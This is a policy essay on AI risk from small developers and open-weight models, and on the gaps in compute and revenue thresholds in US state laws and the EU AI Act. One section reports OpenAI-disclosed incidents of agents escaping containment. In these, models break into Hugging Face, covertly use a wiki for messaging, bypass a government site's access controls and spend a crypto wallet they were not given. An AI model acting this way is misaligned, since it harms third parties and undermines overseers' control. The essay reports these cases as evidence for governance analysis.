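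Defenders had four months to prepare for the short tasks if they knew what Opus could do on the day it came out, but only one month if they needed three months of testing to find out. A laboratory that told governments two months before release would have given them six months. AISI published its comparison in July, after GLM-5.2 was available.

Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then made a bigger jump in April, with some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In June the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the alliance believes that nobody can restrict such abilities to well-meaning users any longer.

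That was somewhat early. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. But by mid-October Epoch AI estimated that the best open model's security skills were six to seven months behind those of the closed models, or about where the closed models had been in March or April.

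Moonshot then lengthened the warning time by weakening K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced this when it introduced the model. Other companies may not do the same, and someone who modifies the model might be able to train some of the ability back in.

### Three months or seven years

Open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on a broad index, whereas a team with $1 million that trains its own model has to wait about seven and a half years to match them. The table compares these two warning times with purely illustrative response times for different defences.

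| Defence | Time needed | Time unprotected after 3 months' warning | Time unprotected after 7.5 years' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a software flaw and deliver the fix | 1 month | None | None |
| Replace the old computers in a country's hospitals | 3 years | 2 years 9 months | None |
| Negotiate and enforce a treaty | 10 years | 9 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months |

Defenders can make only quick repairs with three months' warning. If they have seven and a half years, they can put most ordinary defences in place, and by then their own models are far ahead of the small team's.

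So the danger from small teams currently depends mostly on what a few large companies decide to publish. If they all stopped releasing the weights of their strongest models, small teams would again have to train their own, and the warning time would grow from months to years. It would grow less for richer groups, since at the same 2.5-fold yearly fall in costs, somebody with $100 million would wait only two and a half years to match today's billion-dollar model. Theft of the weights could also eliminate the extra warning overnight.

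None of this applies to a first builder, because no earlier version exists for anyone to learn from.

### What OpenAI disclosed

Small teams have yet to produce anything like the known incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-written summary on a monitoring site, lists the computing company Modal as another victim. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks.

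After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set up a page for disclosing such cases. The first reports under its new disclosure rules came in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The earliest was from January, and most were from May or June.

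In one case OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but it carried on. A second model, meant to grade the work, didn't consistently mark this behaviour as wrong. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks this kind of grading may have helped cause the Hugging Face break-in, because a model learns to cheat more when its cheating goes unpenalised in training.

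On 26 June another model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used it to pay for something it needed. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

If a laboratory takes two or three months to notice what its own model has done, and open models are three months behind, outsiders may get no warning.

The disclosed cases are probably a small sample. *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. It has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring.

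The damage in the published cases seems to have been modest. But the cases happened at OpenAI, one of the best-staffed AI companies, with some of the most capable models, and the company didn't intend any of them. This is strong evidence that large developers can lose track of their systems.

The lack of reports from small teams is only weak evidence that they are safer. OpenAI found most of its cases of agents misbehaving by searching its own records. A team of five with an open model probably keeps few records, has nobody assigned to search them, and has no page for publishing findings. We would therefore expect few reports from such teams whether or not their agents misbehaved.

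### Where attention should go

Pilz and colleagues argue for focusing oversight on the largest laboratories. Most dangerous abilities probably appear there first, and there are few enough of these laboratories for governments to test their models and ask what they have found. They conclude that this oversight can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". It also helps with most of the danger from small teams, since teams that modify, steal or pay to use a model rely on one that somebody else trained, and teams that follow the leaders copy an ability that somebody else showed was possible.

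The opposing argument is that a large laboratory has thousands of employees who might talk, journalists who follow it and customers who notice when something goes wrong. An unknown project has none of these, so danger from it could come without warning. Bostrom adds that waiting for the danger to become obvious may not work, because a society might have only days to respond to a discovery but need years to build the means to do so.

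How much this should count depends on how likely the unseen project is. The record of small teams makes it look unlikely, though not impossible. Even a small chance would justify some attention if it could help, but nobody knows what to look for. Inspectors can count chips, but the kind of first builder Byrnes has in mind would need very few.

The evidence favours focusing most oversight on the large laboratories, where the incidents are happening and regulators know whom to inspect. Byrnes worries about unseen projects more than almost anyone, but he doesn't propose watching for them either. He thinks regulation of people who publish toy models is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He would rather have researchers work out now how to make a brain-like AGI safe, so that the answer exists before anyone needs it, whether in a basement or a large company.

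## What laws aimed at large developers leave out

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also focused on the largest developers. Their laws on advanced general models leave most small teams with few duties or none. Legislators mostly intended this, but some of the gaps come from how they chose to measure size.

### Compute tests and revenue tests

A compute test counts the operations used to train a model, and a revenue test measures what the developer earns. The three states use both tests, while the EU uses compute but not revenue.

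California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies that control it or that it controls. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two tests in almost the same words.

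Under the EU's AI Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties.

At $3 an hour for an H100, 10^23 FLOP costs about $208,000, 10^25 about $21 million and 10^26 about $208 million. If Keen Technologies had spent its entire $20 million on one training run, it would have fallen just short of the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

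| Law | Applies from | Lighter duties | Full duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Also more than $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Also more than $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
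| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Also more than $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Usually more than 10^23 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California and Illinois also forbid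 them to punish safety staff who report such dangers.

Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and tell the state about risks from models they use internally. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws.

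In the EU, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the market has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

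The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in safety parts of machines, but do not change the compute thresholds or the duties of model providers.

### Four developers

The table applies these tests to four kinds of developer, assuming that each releases its model in all four places.

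| Developer | Training compute | The three state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person spending $10,000 | 5×10^21 FLOP | No duties | Probably no duties |
| A run the size of Mirendil-Base, $10 million | 5×10^24 FLOP | No duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| A laboratory with billions of dollars, few staff and no revenue | More than 10^26 FLOP | Short report on each model and incident reports, with no fines for neglecting them | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
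| Someone who spends $10,000 modifying an open model | 5×10^21 FLOP added | Almost certainly no duties | No duties as a model provider |

The lone researcher's $10,000 run uses a twentieth of the compute set as the EU's lower threshold and one 20,000th of the states' threshold. Most models trained at this scale resemble the $998 one that Vergnes trained in his evenings, and it seems about right that the laws impose no duties on their developers.

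The gap would be serious if Byrnes is right, because the AGI he expects would cost only about $40,000 to train. Its builder would not count as a frontier developer in the three states. Even after the AGI had earned $500 million, its builder would not be a large frontier developer, because that category also requires passing the compute test.

EU law partly addresses this. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced models in capability or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and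 the compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model matches the most advanced models in capability must notify the Commission within two weeks, however much the model cost to train.

The states' definitions contain no such exception, and the EU's works only if the builder puts the AGI on the European market and somebody tells the Commission what it can do. A team that kept its AGI to itself would probably do neither.

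Mirendil-Base took at most half the compute of the EU's upper threshold and a twentieth of the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If Mirendil released it under a genuinely free licence, with public weights and architecture, the EU would require only the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Mirendil is now training much larger models and has raised enough money to pass 10^26 FLOP several times over. If it passes that threshold before it has much revenue, it will move down a row in the table.

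### A laboratory without revenue

The laboratory in the third row is essentially Safe Superintelligence (SSI). If SSI spent all of Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment on one training run, the run would use about 24 times the compute in the states' definition. SSI would still not be a large frontier developer, because it had no revenue at last report, and Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI.

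So SSI could train one of the largest models in the world without writing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risk or hiring an auditor. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but in all three states the clause that lets the Attorney General fine developers for not reporting them covers only large developers. In California, SSI's safety staff could still sue if the company punished them for raising concerns.

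New York's original law would have treated SSI differently. It defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She complained that the law imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments of March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this narrowed the group with the heavier duties.

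The revenue test was a mistake, at least as a way of finding dangerous developers. Revenue mostly reflects whether a laboratory has started selling, while spending on compute is related to what it can build. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that sold its first product in February 2027 and took in $2 billion by December would have only the lighter duties until January 2028.

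The EU's rules would cover SSI fully once it released a model there. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SSI has no turnover, so the most the Commission could fine it is €15 million, about a quarter of a percent of the $7 billion it had raised before Nvidia's latest investment.

### Someone else's model

The natural reading of the state laws is that someone who modifies an existing model is a frontier developer only if their own computing meets the 10^26 FLOP threshold, though a court could disagree. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and Illinois's wording is similar. The ambiguity arises because the 10^26 FLOP include the original training run and any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that provision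 could make a frontier developer of anyone who spent $100 fine-tuning a large enough open model.

Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then they have to document only their changes. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about $7 million of computing) for a model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about $70,000).

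A modifier can change a model a great deal while staying below that limit. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost only about 5% as much as training V3. If a separate company had downloaded V3 and done the same work, it would have made one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 without becoming a provider under this rule. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests costs far less.

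Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk doesn't exempt the original developer from its duties, so the developer must consider before release what other people might do with them. In practice, this is the law's main protection against people who modify models in dangerous ways.

### Why legislators exempted small firms

The simplest reason to exempt small developers is that compliance costs about the same whatever a company earns. If a safety framework and the people to carry it out cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but twice the budget of a team with $1 million. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The EU gives the same reason in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) for simplifying its paperwork for small and medium-sized firms.

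Competition is a related reason, because a safety law that only the richest companies can afford to follow protects them from new rivals. Opponents of SB 53 got much of what they wanted on this point. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's sponsors raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns. The sponsors also removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

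Legislators also believed that the danger was at the frontier, as most of the evidence still suggests. But California's legislature added a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

These are good reasons to exempt a lone researcher but poor ones to exempt a laboratory with billions of dollars, which can easily afford a safety framework and is trying to reach the frontier.

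### The veto of SB 1047

A stronger California bill from 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut their models down, and hire an auditor every year. The bill had no revenue test, so a laboratory like SSI would have had all of these duties.

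The bill also covered people who modified existing models. Someone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3×10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have become responsible for the result. Below those thresholds, some responsibility would have stayed with the original developer.

This rule was supposed to protect small developers, but many of them opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, argued that large companies would stop publishing their models if they were held responsible for what others did with them, and that start-ups and universities would then lose the models they depended on. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, so it was probably not an attempt by large companies to keep out small ones. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others supported it and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation.

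Li's objection has held up well. Small teams get most of their power from models that large companies release, so a law can harm them without mentioning them. This dependence also means that holding those companies responsible for the weights they release is one of the few ways to influence what small teams can do.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous".

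Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models but requires less of their developers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rebuilt the bill around a report by experts Newsom had appointed. Newsom may have accepted thresholds once the duties attached to them were mostly about transparency. But nothing in SB 53 addresses his objection about small models.

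### What a training threshold misses

In 2024 Sara Hooker made the most thorough case against these tests in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold written into law will soon be wrong. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from the year before. By the usual count of six operations per parameter per token, the Llama model took about a fifth of the compute to train.

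In the estimates Byrnes collected, the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, or 20 to 27 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed SB 53 would need 10^25 at some point in 2027, and its developer would have no duties in any of the three states.

DeepSeek's V3 was below every high threshold. Training it took about 4×10^24 FLOP, based on the chip hours DeepSeek reported, which is less than half the EU's upper threshold. Magic's larger training run took about 1.6×10^24 FLOP.

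The problem is worse for followers with small budgets. At current prices, a million dollars buys about 5×10^23 FLOP, so a team with that much money can't reach 10^25 FLOP however long it waits. It catches up with today's models by needing less compute than their developers did, so a fixed threshold will never cover it, even when its model has all the capabilities that made today's models worth regulating.

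Distillation creates a similar gap, because the student's total leaves out the computing used to train the teacher. The AI Act counts the computing a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but even the 800,000 examples used to train R1's students would have taken very little computing to generate. New York's original law counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million in computing. But the law's duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total, so this clause would have missed small teams, and the amended law has no such clause.

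Thresholds also leave out the computing that a model uses after training. By the estimate cited earlier, long reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and the states'. The thresholds also don't cover how many copies of a model someone runs, though a malicious user could do far more harm with 10,000 copies of a capable model than with one.

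### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim, who worked with Pilz on how efficiency gains spread, and Leonie Koessler answered most of these points in "Training Compute Thresholds", also from 2024. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then to use tests to decide what the developer must do.

Compute has advantages for that purpose. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is a single number that outsiders can check, at least roughly, from the chips and electricity used. A compute threshold also excludes nearly all developers. Under a law that began with capability, regulators would have to test thousands of models to find the few that matter, or rely on developers to test their own.

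The findings of Mertens and colleagues support Heim and Koessler at the frontier. Compute explains most of the differences in performance there, so the largest training runs are a good place to start looking for the most capable models. Compute is a worse guide to performance behind the frontier, where small teams are.

Hooker didn't want to stop using compute as a measure entirely either. She suggested updating the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments will add those measures and keep the thresholds current.

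The European Commission has to adjust the EU's threshold when technology requires it, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't dangerous. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General adjust them by regulation, but the sponsors removed that power. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, but it ordinarily can't change the two tests because they are in the statute.

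Revising the thresholds may not help with small teams anyway. California's department has to keep the definition of a frontier model in line with the most advanced models, and the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced" developers. As the largest training runs grow, that will usually mean raising the thresholds. Covering a dangerous model that is cheap to train would mean lowering them, and a threshold low enough to include Byrnes's AGI would also include many harmless models.

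So a compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which large laboratories to inspect, and it should stay for that purpose. It doesn't work for people who modify or distill existing models, or for a first builder whose method needs little compute, and no change to the threshold would fix that.

### Laws with no size test

A small developer is still subject to ordinary law. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes with or without AI. People injured by a careless developer can sue for negligence, and sometimes under product liability law. Copyright and data protection law also apply to one person with a rented GPU.

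A few AI laws also apply. When developers make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public in California, the state requires them to publish documentation about their training data. The summary in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) mentions no minimum size, so the requirement may apply to the person who spent $10,000.

The EU's rules on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, though small firms can use simpler forms. The EU's outright bans also apply to developers of any size. Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They prohibit selling or using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break the law without intending its system to make such images, if the system makes them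 easily and lacks reasonable safeguards. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open image model and releases the result could therefore be liable, whatever the modification cost.

These bans apply to particular harms that legislators had already seen. For loss of control or a large cyberattack, a small developer mostly faces laws that apply after the damage is done. Those laws may deter a careful company with assets to lose, but a team with $1 million can pay only a thousandth of a $1 billion loss, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to stop someone who wrongly believes a system is safe. The authorities might not hear about a near miss, because SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical incidents involving models below its threshold.

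## Proposals for reaching small developers

Apart from compute thresholds, most proposals for reaching small developers would affect teams that depend on a large company's model, but a team that doesn't need one is much harder to reach.

Suppose five people have invented a learning method like the one Byrnes expects. They mean well, and they have told nobody. They rent two machines with eight H100s each, and their training run takes 2×10^22 FLOP. The run lasts 36 days and, at $3 an hour per chip, costs about $42,000.

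### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud company already knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. In "Governing Through the Cloud" (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use this knowledge by having providers verify their customers' identities, keep records and report very large training jobs. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for foreign customers of American providers in January 2024. The part about AI training was based on an order that President Trump revoked a year later.

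Customer checks would mainly catch people who have obtained a large model and need somewhere to run or retrain it. Retraining all of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 560 H100s, which a thief without a data centre would have to rent. Ordinary customers would lose some privacy and fill in some forms, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

Providers would find it hard to identify the five-person group. If they had to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the state laws, the group's run would be 5,000 times too small to report. A threshold low enough to include the group would also cover a good deal of academic research, since 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft international agreement. Providers also can't tell from the bill whether a customer's learning method is new. A group could avoid the checks altogether by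 buying its own chips.

### Duties that depend on ability

Duties could depend on what a model can do, regardless of what it cost to train, as they partly do under EU law. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a US definition based on dangerous abilities. This would close the biggest gap in covering developers who catch up with the leaders, because a cheap model that matched today's best would bring the same duties.

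The drawback is that regulators would find out late what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that governments can track the chips and energy used in large training runs, and that scaling laws roughly predict the resulting model's abilities. Neither helps with a new method that needs little compute, so somebody has to test the finished model.

A developer may also prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous. If discovering a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues. A law could require the same tests of everyone, and the computing for them needn't be expensive. One attempt on AISI's simulated corporate network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, so a hundred attempts would cost $4,600. The main expense is finding people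 who can run the tests properly and interpret the results, and most of the developers paying for the tests would have harmless models.

A law of this kind would at least cover the five people, unlike the state laws. If they were conscientious, they could also learn from it what to do and whom to call. But nobody would know to check on them, and their system might already be dangerous to run by the time it was ready to test.

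### Open weights and distillation

Governments could require developers to test a model, remove its dangerous abilities, or wait before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, and the model was then two months behind the best closed model. If Moonshot had been required to wait six months, the model would have been nearly eight months behind at publication. Software companies could have used the extra time to fix many flaws in their products.

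Limiting the release of strong open models is the most direct way to reach people who modify existing models, and it puts the duty on companies that can afford it. But small teams would get strong models later or not at all, and academics would have fewer models to study. The main difficulty is that the strongest open models are Chinese. An American rule would mostly stop American companies from publishing, while people kept downloading models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. It also couldn't recall models that are already public.

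Limits on distillation apply to paid services instead. The large laboratories already ban suspicious accounts and hide their models' detailed reasoning, and a law could add identity checks or penalties. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see how a model reached its answer. These measures may slow a company that needs millions of examples, but they can hardly stop a small team. The accounts that Anthropic complained about averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so two of them could have collected the thousand worked solutions used to train s1. A team can also use an open model as the teacher.

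Neither kind of rule would affect the five people, who train from scratch and copy nobody.

### Liability and insurance

Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, is the usual remedy when people can't pay for the damage they might do. If an insurer put the chance of a $1 billion loss at 1 in 10,000 each year, it would need an annual premium of at least $100,000, more than twice what the five people spend on computing. The insurer would also want to inspect their work first. That inspection might help them more than anything else in these proposals, because an outsider would ask what they were about to switch on.

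But insurers have no record of losses from which to estimate that 1 in 10,000, and none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Harmless projects would have to buy cover too, and many would give up. The law would still depend on the group coming forward.

Dean Ball has proposed a gentler arrangement, in which developers who meet the standards of a private certifying body get some protection from lawsuits over misuse of their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that the government would license these bodies and review them periodically but otherwise mostly leave them alone. A company with a product and a legal department might join, but a small team working in secret has little reason to.

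### The draft international agreement

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft agreement with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in all other countries. The restrictions would last as long as necessary, potentially decades.

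The table lists the limits on training, with two times for each. The shorter time uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, and the longer one uses the usual working rate of 4×10^14 FLOP per second.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Cost at $3 an hour | Time on 16 H100s | A past run over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report the run and get approval | $21,000 | 7 to 18 days | Marin's 129-billion-parameter model |
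| 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a finished model | Banned | $210,000 | 2.4 to 6 months | The reinforcement learning behind R1, judging by its cost |
| 10^24 FLOP | Banned | $2.1 million | 2 to 5 years | DeepSeek V3 |

The draft's figures are correct. Sixteen H100s at that speed do about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the first limit in 7.3 days and the last in two years. The ban begins at a hundredth of the compute threshold in the American state laws.

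Under one proposal, anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two eight-chip machines. Larger clusters, such as three of these machines in the same building, would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors would verify what the chips were doing.

### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so they set the ban's threshold slightly below the level of the strong models of August 2025, which they thought were safe. They also expect better methods to make any fixed limit less strict every year.

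They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22 after

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) = 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without asking. At the slower 1.75-fold rate for GPT-2, this would take about eight years. The permitted cluster would have to shrink just as fast. Sixteen chips become five after a year and fewer than one after three, so inspectors would eventually have to watch gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

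The draft's alternative is to stop the methods from improving. It restricts research that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train it. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities, which would include the work behind Covenant-72B. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Brain-inspired AI could also be restricted if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

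### Would it stop the five people?

On paper, the proposal would reach this team. Their rented machines are in a large data centre, which would be a declared facility. Their training run is twice the size that needs approval, so they would have to hand over their code and data and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Runs of that size may use only methods on an approved list, and a new method wouldn't be on it.

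If they bought 16 H100s and put them in an office, they would be breaking the same rules, but no inspector would have a reason to go there. If a better version of the method needed only 5×10^21 FLOP, the run would need no permission, although the research might still be illegal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and that the agreement would not be robust if such a method succeeded. They think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably not hard to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors could make at most 20 surprise visits a year in any one country, and each would need American and Chinese consent.

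The draft relies heavily on people to make up for this. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked, and informants could get asylum. That is feasible for the 5,000 or so technical staff who Scher and colleagues estimate work at the top companies, but much less so for the millions of people with some technical knowledge of AI. A large project is also more likely to have an informant than a small one. If each member independently had a 10% chance of reporting the project, a team of 50 would almost certainly include an informant, while a team of five would have only a 41% chance.

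Countries that refuse to join are a further problem. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This is persuasive for a data centre the size of OpenAI's, but less so for a team of five, which can use chips already sold. As a last resort, the draft lets members use sanctions, cyberattacks and targeted military force against a project, but members would have to find the project before using any of these measures.

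### Scientific freedom and power

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite precedents for it. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule on it. They also cite the export rules that restricted strong encryption until 1996, a less encouraging precedent because encryption software spread around the world anyway.

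A committee would also have trouble recognising the research it was meant to ban. Few people in 2017 would have seen the Transformer, which its inventors tested on translation, as a step towards superintelligence, and a committee cautious enough to stop it would also have stopped hundreds of papers that led nowhere. A ban would slow some safety research too, because researchers learn how capable models fail partly by training them. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls a similar proposal from the Future of Life Institute futile and potentially dangerous.

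The agreement would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. Each could veto any decision of the body that defined forbidden research, and both would know where most of the world's AI chips were and what leading researchers were doing. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people, which would be far worse. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, people would live under these powers for a long time with little benefit.

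MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for all this doesn't exist and suggests starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure.

### Leaving small developers alone

Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, want regulators to concentrate on the largest companies. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. This is a better test than the revenue test in the state laws because it can cover a company that never sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would be covered as soon as it planned to spend more than a fifth of Nvidia's reported $5 billion in one year.

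Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a test based on company size would need less updating than a compute threshold, because a company's size changes more slowly than the technology. It would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as weak security around a secret algorithm. A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts already know how to deal with that in banking and labour law. Regulators have little time and few experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulators didn't use them on startups.

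The five people would be free to carry on, because even if they paid themselves $200,000 each, they would spend about a thousandth of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if dangerous abilities spread widely, regulating large companies may not be enough, and "we do not have any very good answer" for the rest. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such rules would work without close cooperation between countries.

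Byrnes also sees no point in trying to regulate research on toy models, and he argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that campaigns to pause AI may even help the researchers who do it. The campaigns are mostly about language models, so a researcher who wants to replace language models with something more powerful can tell the campaigners they are on the same side. Byrnes still thinks teaching people about the danger is slightly helpful.

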